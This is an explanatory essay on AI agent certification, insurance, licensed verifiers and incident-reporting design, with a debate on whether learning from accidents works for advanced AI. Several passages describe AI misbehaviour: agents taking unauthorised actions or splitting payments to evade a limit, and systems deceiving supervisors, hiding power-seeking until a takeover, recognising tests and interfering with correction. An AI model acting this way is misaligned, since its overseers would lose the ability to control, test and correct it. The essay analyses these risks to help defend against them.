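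Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to adapt faster than legislators, who they think will either restrict too much or write rules that soon go out of date. They say this will happen only if someone in the market has both the ability and the incentive to assess risk. They concede that nobody can yet model the risks of the most advanced AI systems well enough. AIUC is one of several organisations working on this.

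Their other historical examples are Underwriters' Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers set up in 1959. The institute developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. The essay credits it with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though part of that fall came before the institute existed.

In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* extended the argument. Its 37 authors came from AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. They believe that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Their plan has eight parts, including shared incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. One of their precedents is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists studied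 malpractice insurers' files to learn how patients had been harmed, which gave the whole profession evidence it could use.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC launched in July 2025, planning to build what Fortune (2025) described as insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also acts with some independence, such as by issuing a refund or changing a file. The company's standard, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent with its tools, data and permissions, because a test of the underlying model alone cannot show whether a company has set up its own agent safely. AIUC gave this reason in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

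The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and risks to society. Many are familiar from computer security, such as limiting who can change the system and keeping logs. Others are specific to AI, such as safeguards against "hallucinated" outputs (false statements presented as fact) and against tool calls that go beyond what the agent is allowed to do. A company must also write plans for responding to a security breach, a harmful output, or a hallucination that costs customers money.

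AIUC illustrates the process with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool:

1. The company restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions and logs every call. It may also require a person to approve sensitive payments, but that control is optional.
2. An outside auditor examines evidence that these controls exist, such as the settings and the logs.
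3. A tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job.
4. The company fixes what the tester found, and the tester tries again. The report records the findings, the fixes and the remaining risk.

AIUC-1 requires outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover attacks on the system, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, hallucinations, tool calls, and any other risks the company has listed for its product. AIUC-1 does not set a maximum failure rate. UL's standard for ground-fault interrupters has a time limit that any laboratory can check, whereas AIUC-1 requires the company to have experts test for hallucinations and to record the results and fixes. Testers choose methods to suit each product's risks, so two certified agents may have faced quite different tests.

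AIUC accredits the auditors, who assess the client's controls. It runs the recurring technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The client chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them.

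AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for the failures of certified agents. This incentive is weaker the smaller AIUC's share of each loss. Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable, whose agents write software, had obtained a certificate with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Other insurers therefore presumably carry at least part of the risk. They also have reason to want strict tests, but they do not run the tests.

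A company needs the certificate to buy AIUC's insurance. The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. AIUC has told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate guarantees nothing and that reliance on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence".

The standard changes much more often than the National Electrical Code, which has a three-year cycle. An update in the first quarter of 2026 merged two requirements into others, and the July release followed. It is unclear whether incidents prompted any of these changes. None of the 51 requirements cites an incident as its reason, whereas the 1897 electrical code justified a rule by noting that people stored oily waste behind switchboards. AIUC publishes its change history separately, so the reasons for a clause may appear there.

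AIUC-1 encourages each company to learn from its own failures. Its guidance suggests updating the company's list of risks after an incident and reviewing attack patterns every quarter. But it doesn't require the company to share what it learns with AIUC or other companies. An insured company would have to disclose a loss only if it wanted to claim for it.

### UL's certificate for products that contain AI

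On 31 October 2025, UL Solutions, the commercial successor to Underwriters Laboratories, published UL 3115, a set of certification requirements for products that contain AI. The company says its assessments cover robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness, security and several other qualities.

UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which UL can issue and revise without taking it through a consensus committee. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, says that this allows quick updates and that an outline like UL 3115 may later become a full standard. But makers, users and inspectors don't get the votes that a committee would give them.

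The method also differs from the one used in Merrill's laboratory above the fire station, which tested the switches and sockets themselves. UL now certifies AI products "entirely through document review", in Slone's words, using documents from customers that show how they built their systems. Slone also mentions testing how a system responds under different conditions, but since UL does no physical testing, the reviewers are presumably reading customers' test results. A dishonest or careless customer could therefore mislead them in a way that wasn't possible when the laboratory tested the products itself.

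According to Slone, the certificate covers only one version of a product, for one use, at one time, and UL expects to monitor and recertify products as they change. An electrical laboratory can test a few sockets and, with factory inspections, certify thousands of identical ones. But an AI developer can change a product that customers already own, so the laboratory has to keep checking it after the sale.

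### Licensed verifiers

An insurer can't easily see how a client uses AI or whether the client's safeguards exist. To deal with this problem, the nonprofit Fathom has proposed that governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against measurable standards. A company that passes would gain a legal benefit, and insurers could use the result when setting its premium.

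*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends the idea and describes the laws and bills that would put it into practice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report, and Fathom paid for it.

| Measure | Who would license the verifiers | What verification would do | Status in early August 2026 |
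|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Count as evidence in civil lawsuits | Law; pilot starts 1 July 2027 |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | Attorney general | Create a presumption that the company is not liable | In committee |
| California, Senate Bill 813 | The state | Shield the company from some liability | Bill |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Meet a legal duty on large developers | Discussion draft |

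Connecticut divides the work roughly as Merrill's generation did, but with government in place of the insurers. The state decides which harms companies must prevent, and the verifiers write the technical criteria and check whether companies meet them. Companies take part voluntarily, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

The federal draft would make verification compulsory for companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and every six months after that, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. After a serious incident, the government could order an extra audit. The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

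Ohio's bill offers companies the strongest protection. An injured person could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a danger it discovered later. Someone harmed by ordinary carelessness would probably lose. That could limit how much insurers can do to make AI safer, because they learn from claims and the bill would prevent some claims from succeeding.

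The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and would look for lenient ones. CSIS replies that rating agencies had no comparable public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Even under these rules, a verifier could be lenient to keep a client's business, so much depends on whether the state is willing to withdraw a licence.

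### The case for public reporting

A company that finds a fault in its own AI system can fix it quietly. If it tells its competitors, they benefit without giving anything in return, and what it disclosed may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Keeping quiet can therefore be sensible for each company, even as the industry repeats the same mistakes. CSIS expects firms to share routine failures if doing so is safe, but thinks some will never disclose severe ones "unless required to do so".

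Supporters of public reporting doubt that insurers can fill this gap. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, found that they "are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, concluded that regulators should require standardised AI incident data instead of waiting for insurers to produce it. Both they and many insurers look to aviation as the model.

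On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

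A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, which also serves as proof of filing. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. The remaining text goes into a public database.

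The FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. According to CSIS, the system receives tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year that no regulator would otherwise see.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. Its investigators examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, but the Board's rules bar anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. The Board then publishes a probable cause and recommends changes.

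The Board cannot order anyone to carry out its recommendations. The department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The law also bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. The Board looks for the cause, and the courts decide separately who should pay. An insurer investigating a claim has to consider both the cause and who should pay, and its findings usually stay private.

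### Designs for an AI reporting system

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and asked experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, has a chapter on adverse-event reporting. The term comes from medicine, where regulators collect reports of harm from drugs and devices after they go on sale. The experts argue that even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so government also needs to watch what happens once people start using AI systems.

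The experts favour requiring developers to report certain harms and letting users report voluntarily. The first list of reportable harms would be short and clearly defined, and officials would update it periodically. Officials would also pass reports to the agencies responsible for the area concerned, which might then find gaps in their own powers. The experts warn that the system needs clear definitions and enough staff. A short list makes the duty easier to enforce, but it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of, so officials would have to rely on voluntary reports to learn of unexpected ones.

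In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that any designer has to make. They discuss when each option suits the purpose, without prescribing one system for AI. For example, reports could go to a regulator, which can act on them, or to an agency without such powers, which people may find easier to trust. Wei and Heim also count near misses, events that could have caused harm, as incidents.

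CSIS more specifically proposes a federal AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement and standards. It would have a voluntary track, which NIST could start without new legislation, and a mandatory track, which would probably need a statute. The table compares both tracks with the aviation system, using Wei and Heim's seven choices.

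| Choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | CSIS's voluntary track | CSIS's mandatory track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find hazards before they cause accidents | Estimate how often AI fails | Bring out failures that companies would hide |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation staff, to NASA | Companies, to NIST | Companies, to NIST |
| Type of incident | Flight safety | Routine failures | Failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure |
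| Harm or near miss | Near misses and mistakes | Left open | Severe incidents above a set threshold |
| Enforcement | None | None | Required by law |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | NIST removes names | Protection from lawsuits and public-records requests |
| What follows | Alerts and a public database | Data that insurers can use in pricing | Left open |

In aviation, individual pilots, who risk losing a licence, can report to NASA without their employer's permission. The CSIS proposal instead offers its protection to companies, so an engineer who sees a dangerous failure would depend on an employer to report it, unless the final design gave staff their own channel.

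CSIS also does not propose an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board. NIST might receive a report that a hospital's AI system gave the wrong dose, but someone would still have to find out whether the cause was the model, the data or how the hospital installed it. The extra audits in the federal draft come closest to such an investigation, although the developer's own verifier might carry them out.

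CSIS expects less resistance to sharing information about AI failures than there is in computer security, arguing that a published software flaw shows attackers where to strike, whereas news that an AI system approved a false invoice gives them nothing comparable. This is plausible for ordinary errors but less convincing when someone has tricked an agent into misbehaving, because an exact account would help others repeat the trick. AIUC-1 recommends restricting access to records of tests that attempt such tricks for this reason, and a public database would probably have to leave out the same details.

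The database is the first of CSIS's four recommendations, and the other three depend on its data. One of these is for state insurance regulators and federal agencies to form a working group on the AI exclusions that insurers are adding to business policies. The group would advise on how broad these exclusions should be, identify the losses that nobody covers, and set a date by which insurers must say whether each policy covers AI. CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers.

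The last is a federal backstop for correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from one cause, such as a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. CSIS would copy the arrangement for American nuclear power. Each company would carry its own insurance, the industry would jointly fund a second layer, and the government would cover only losses beyond those two layers. AIUC and its co-authors have suggested about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. CSIS wants private money used first so that insurers and developers still lose money in a disaster they could have prevented.

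### Where the two proposals agree and where they part

Supporters of the insurance proposal also want information about failures from sources other than insurance claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper with 37 authors, recommends a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modeled on aviation's. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, including which safeguard limited the loss and what the company then changed. People writing a standard would need those details. Supporters of both proposals also want someone other than the developer to check the developer's work.

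They would still have to agree on what to count. AIUC's definition of an incident includes unauthorised actions and failures of important safeguards, even if nobody is harmed. Under a definition that requires harm, an unauthorised payment by an agent would be only a near miss if it were reversed an hour later.

The main disagreement is over whether companies will report serious failures in exchange for confidentiality. If they will, a voluntary database may be enough, and insurers can help run it. Otherwise, only a legal duty will get those failures reported. Supporters of insurance also assume that insurers will cover AI and require safeguards as a condition. But an insurer can avoid the same losses more cheaply by excluding AI from its policies, which leaves it with no AI claims to learn from and no AI clients to inspect.

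Some harms also don't lead to insurance claims. A company that loses money because of a chatbot has a reason to file a claim, but if a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to millions of people, perhaps nobody notices a loss large enough to claim for. A public system could collect such cases only if people recognised them as failures and reported them.

Insurers can change a policy's terms at renewal, while a legislature may take years to amend a reporting law. That speed is an advantage only if insurers know what to change. Both proposals also depend on someone turning an account of one failure into a test that will catch the next, since collecting claims or publishing reports doesn't produce such a test by itself.

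## Two arguments that learning from accidents will not work for general-purpose AI

Supporters of insurance and supporters of public reporting disagree about who should collect reports of AI failures, but both assume that people will be able to use the lessons. Some critics dispute this, saying that general-purpose models change so often, and their makers understand them so poorly, that a lesson from one failure may not apply to the next version. Others fear a failure so severe that nobody could recover and try again.

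### A product that keeps changing

A ground-fault interrupter has one fixed job. A general-purpose model doesn't, and its developer can't list every use in advance. One customer may ask it to summarise a contract while another connects it to a payment system. Developers also release new models every few months, while the limits a ground-fault interrupter has to meet do not go out of date.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can gain abilities after a laboratory has tested it, even if the developer leaves it unchanged. A company can let the model compute for longer on each question or have it try many answers. It can also turn a modest model into a capable agent by adding "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. Engineers can also compress a model until it runs on a home computer, where no cloud provider can monitor it.

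Laws that classify models by the amount of computation used in training can miss these gains. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that computes for longer on each answer. The second model's training would be a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. These gains are another reason to test a model together with its tools, as AIUC does, and to repeat the test when they change.

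### What steam boilers taught, and how slowly

Engineers have sold dangerous machines that they did not yet understand. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, compared the software of the day with early nineteenth-century steam engines. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

James Watt's engines used steam at low pressure, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and steamboat owners bought them. The U.S. Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

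Engineers soon learned a lot about the engine, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added a valve to release steam at a dangerous pressure and a lead plug meant to melt if the boiler overheated. But explosions kept increasing. Engineers had designed the devices with a poor understanding of boilers, and operators often overrode them to get more work out of the engine.

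The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years experimenting on boilers, partly with federal money. Its reports disproved popular theories about the explosions and gave guidelines for safer designs. Congress passed an effective law for steamboats in 1852 but did not extend it to locomotives or factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had begun enforcing strict standards in the late nineteenth century. The United States later adopted uniform boiler codes through the work of its mechanical engineers' society.

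Leveson called trial and error "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge". The history of boilers supports her, since an effective law came half a century after the engines and covered only some of them. It also suggests that counting accidents is not enough to produce a good requirement. The explosions created demand for a remedy, but engineers needed experiments to find one, much as they later needed Charles Dalziel's measurements to set a trip level for shock protection.

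Leveson found similar mistakes in software. Aircraft makers had several teams write the same program separately, then ran all the versions and used the majority answer. They borrowed this method from hardware, where identical parts wear out at different times. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs also fail independently. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. They restored hardware protection only after massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

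Programmers wrote the Therac-25's software line by line, so investigators could look for the faulty lines. Developers instead train a general-purpose model on data and often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so the gap between use and understanding is wider than the one Leveson described. She wanted engineers to keep critical systems simple, make them more complex only as experience allowed, and test their safety methods by experiment. She did not conclude that they should give up on learning from failures.

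### When nobody agrees on what would prove safety

Some people on forums where AI researchers discuss standards object that other industries already knew roughly what "safe" meant when they wrote their rules. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a very powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree even about what kind of evidence would be enough.

A standards committee can work despite this disagreement. If its members can't agree on how to show that a product is safe enough, they can publish a standard that the product cannot meet. Where the law requires products to comply before they are sold, the maker can't sell it. Uncertainty counts against the product, as it did when the New York underwriters refused to accept wiring until they had seen a sample and a certificate.

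This approach depends on a government willing to keep a popular product off the market. It also gives the maker no guidance on making the product safe, so someone still has to do that research. Leveson suggested that standards for critical software set general criteria for acceptable methods instead of naming specific ones, because nobody had shown which methods worked. Such criteria can remain useful when the technology changes, but two inspectors may apply them differently. The 1897 electrical code avoided much of this problem by specifying distances that anyone could measure.

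### Fast models, slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there is more time than critics claim. They think a new AI ability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised work and dealt with regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on a paper he wrote with Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He writes that there is work to do on catastrophic risks but that society is on track.

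If they are right, a standards committee only has to keep pace with the use of AI in hospitals, banks and power stations, which changes more slowly than the models do. Electricity spread gradually too, and the electrical code grew with it. How fast AI is improving, and whether committees can revise their rules in time, are separate empirical questions.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their argument, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A sudden change could still come later, and records of slow adoption can't rule it out.

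Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their own claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They explain that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without first reorganising a company.

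For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could take down major websites. Defenders responded with better software updates, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, they would improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They admit that governments have invested too little in such measures.

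Resilience is close to the electrical model because people strengthen their defences after each attack, but it works only if they survive with enough left to rebuild. The other objection to learning from accidents is about cases where they might not.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that people can't manage such risks by trial and error because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Existing habits and institutions were shaped by wars, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl, all of which left survivors who could change the rules. He concluded that people must anticipate existential threats and accept the drawbacks of acting before there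 is any evidence of harm.

His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing that person in the process.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the case more strongly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title doesn't say so, but a sympathetic *Book Review* explains that they mean superintelligence built under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. MIRI's *The Problem*, written separately from the book, starts from leading AI companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a person can do.

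Bostrom's claim about trial and error is true by definition for a disaster that ends humanity. To apply it to AI, one also has to accept certain premises:

1. An AI failure of this kind is possible.
2. Smaller failures beforehand would not reveal its cause.
3. Safeguards that people have tested on weaker systems may not hold on stronger ones.

The argument fails without premise 1. If premise 1 is true, either of the other two is enough to cause trouble. People might get no useful warning, or they might understand the warning but have no safe way to test the remedy at full strength.

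### Is such a failure possible?

According to a review in Lawfare, the book's conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The reviewer thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle these questions and perhaps cannot.

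Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for a lack of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their work will destroy the world. But we would also expect direct evidence to be lacking if the danger lies with systems that nobody has built. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thinks strong evidence for or against this risk is inherently difficult to give, and that people therefore often fall back on prior beliefs, self-interest and group loyalty.

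Researchers can test parts of the premise by measuring whether a model can break into computers, deceive its supervisors or pursue a goal after someone tells it to stop. If new models consistently failed at these tasks, the premise would look less likely. Success would make it more likely, but would not show that a system could defeat every human response.

The AI system might also have only one attempt, because if it tried to seize power and failed, people would know and could shut it down. That gives some hope for premise 2 as well, since a failed takeover would be a very informative near miss. But people might respond by fixing that one system while other developers carried on, and a later system might succeed.

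Bostrom did not think people need proof before they act. Before the first atomic explosion, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counted it as a risk because scientists at the time were not certain. They couldn't settle the question by setting off the bomb, so they had to rely on theory. There is no comparably well-tested theory of superintelligence.

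A Jotwell essay summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's view that laws written now against the catastrophic harms of human-level AI would be premature and misdirected. The history of boilers gives some support to both this view and the case for foresight. Watt correctly predicted explosions decades before they became common, but nobody could yet have written a good boiler code. A government that acts early may therefore do better to limit exposure or fund research than to prescribe a detailed design.

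### Would smaller failures give a warning?

Near misses can reveal the cause of a disaster before it happens, as the one at United Airlines did six weeks before the TWA crash. Some alignment researchers expect similar warnings from AI. A system may try to deceive people before it is good at deception, and researchers can study the attempt. They can also stage tests in which misbehavior would hurt nobody, for example by giving a model fake credentials and watching whether it uses them.

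How useful these warnings are depends partly on how AI systems go wrong. A system that cuts corners or misunderstands its task will probably cause minor failures as well as major ones. A power-seeking system that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed in taking power. Staged tests might miss such a system for the same reason, especially if it could recognise a test.

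Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he compares the problem with France's defences before the Second World War. France had learned from the previous war and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It expected the forested Ardennes to delay an invader for at least three days. German troops came through faster, and France fell before it could apply this new lesson. French commanders had ignored war games that pointed to the danger.

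People can also draw the wrong lesson from a smaller accident. Owners and operators took most of the blame for exploding boilers, and few critics looked at the designers. Leveson saw the same habit of blaming operators after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, although equipment failures started it and poor instruments misled the staff. If an AI agent deletes a company's files and the company blames the employee who gave it access, other companies will learn to restrict access but may learn nothing about the model.

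Investigators could partly test this premise by searching, after each serious AI failure, for earlier and smaller failures with the same cause. If they usually found some, a reporting system would probably catch many such problems before they became serious. The search would cover only failures that people had noticed and survived, so finding earlier failures could reduce the worry about a concealed and fatal one but not remove it.

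### Would tested safeguards still hold?

Yudkowsky mainly emphasizes the difference between a safe test and real use. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that failing on the "first really dangerous try is fatal". Developers can test safeguards only on systems that couldn't kill everyone if the safeguards failed, so the first real trial takes place under new conditions. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when even a dishonest person has good reason to return the ten dollars.

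He also uses two space missions to show how hard it is to test for conditions that engineers can't reproduce. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine started. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had matched the whole journey.

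A failure can also remove the ability to correct it. NASA could send new software by radio to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. AI developers can also update their products remotely, which is an advantage over a manufacturer that has to recall thousands of sockets. They lose that advantage if the failure damages the means of correction or if the AI system interferes with it.

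These cases show that careful engineers can fail on a first attempt, but not how often AI safeguards will fail. Yudkowsky chose failures as his examples, and other probes reached Mars. Researchers could measure the trend by developing a safeguard on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to later ones. More frequent failures with each generation would support the premise, while a safeguard that held through several large increases in ability would count against it. Even then, the last step, to a system that could overpower people, would remain untested. Researchers therefore disagree mostly about how far results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and few think they don't apply at all.

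### Arguing for safety first, and still learning from accidents

Industries that cannot tolerate many accidents can use both foresight and experience. In nuclear power, an operator must persuade a regulator that a safety system will work before using it. Leveson describes how Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, obtained a licence for the country's first fully computerised reactor shutdown system. It kept the program to about 6,000 lines of simple code, added hardware timers to catch some software errors, and checked the program with mathematical methods as well as ordinary tests.

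The company also kept design rules from its older, non-computerised shutdown systems. One long-standing rule of reactor design requires the equipment that shuts a reactor down to be independent of the equipment that runs it. Leveson describes such rules as knowledge engineers gained from successes and failures. An advance safety argument can therefore contain lessons from old accidents. She criticised the plan for Britain's Sizewell B reactor, whose 100,000 lines of software combined control with shutdown, because nobody could check so much code as thoroughly.

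Accidents then reveal what was missing from the argument. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear engineers had paid little attention to how operators would read their instruments. During the accident, the computer that printed alarms fell hours behind, while the staff had minutes to decide what to do. The commission that investigated found that basic design flaws had led to the operators' errors, so engineers had something specific to change.

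Parts of this approach could work for AI. A bank can't verify everything a model might do, but it can write a short program that blocks any payment above a limit, and check that program thoroughly. The bank should run the program separately so that the model can't change it. Ansari found that someone who retrains a model can remove protections built into it, while controls outside the model can survive retraining. If the model finds a way around the limit, for example by splitting one payment into many, the bank can add a rule to block that.

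The analogy with electrical codes is weakest for the failures that worry Yudkowsky most. Reactor engineers can calculate how a chain reaction behaves, but nobody can yet predict a powerful model's behaviour from its internal structure. Yudkowsky also points out that Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the Chernobyl reactor would not explode, and that reactors of that design ran for years before one did. Engineers could learn from Chernobyl because other reactors were still running and people were still there to change them. An outside control on a superintelligent system might have to work the first time, because a failure might leave nobody to correct it.

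## Whether AI failures are reported in a form others can learn from

A small AI failure can warn people of a larger one only if somebody records it and people outside the company involved can read the record. Most of the public record of AI failures comes from news stories. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws that make companies report some failures to government, but these laws mainly cover severe harm and don't require anyone to publish the reports.

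### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Anyone can submit an account, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) analysed a copy of the database that held 3,805 accounts of 815 incidents, an average of almost five per incident.

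The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that searches news media. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, reports 362 incidents for 2025.

These totals depend partly on where editors draw the line between incidents. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, everything happened in one building on one day, so the database could easily list the news stories under one incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask how to count a failure that recurs, or harm that one model causes to many people. If a model gives 500 patients the same wrong dose, a database could list one incident or 500.

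A rising total also doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

If AI use doubled in a year and the share of harms that reach the news rose by half, the number of reported harms would triple (2 × 1.5), even if AI were as safe per use as before. The number could also stay flat while a problem grew, if journalists had stopped covering it.

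News coverage is also skewed towards sudden, dramatic events, especially ones reported in English. Press clippings about electric shocks had a similar fault in the 1970s, but officials could check them against other records and knew roughly how many homes had electricity. AI companies rarely publish how many people use a model for a particular purpose, so nobody can turn the 362 incidents into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum, which is still useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened.

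### Harm that no single report would show

Some harm would stay hidden even if every victim filed a report. Suppose that 10 million people ask a chatbot about their medicines, and that 200,000 of them (2%) would make a harmful dosing mistake in a year anyway. A new version of the chatbot explains doses slightly less clearly, and the rate rises to 2.1%. That is 10,000 more people harmed, but their cases look just like the other 200,000, so a doctor treating one of them would have no particular reason to suspect the chatbot.

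A comparison of rates could reveal the difference. The developer could give the new version to randomly chosen users, keep others on the old one and compare how many in each group made a mistake. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group would need about 315,000 people:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.021 × 0.979) / 0.001² ≈ 315,000

The factor 7.84 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. A large AI company has enough users for this test, but it usually doesn't know who took the wrong dose. To find out, someone would have to link its usage records to medical records or survey both groups.

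Mengesha and colleagues made a rougher estimate for a real problem. Some chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. After removing duplicates and general commentary, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD monitor, which they counted as four harms.

The researchers then estimated the number of conversations by combining estimates of how many Americans used chatbots with data from OpenAI. The company had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published test results showing how often its models responded badly.

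| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

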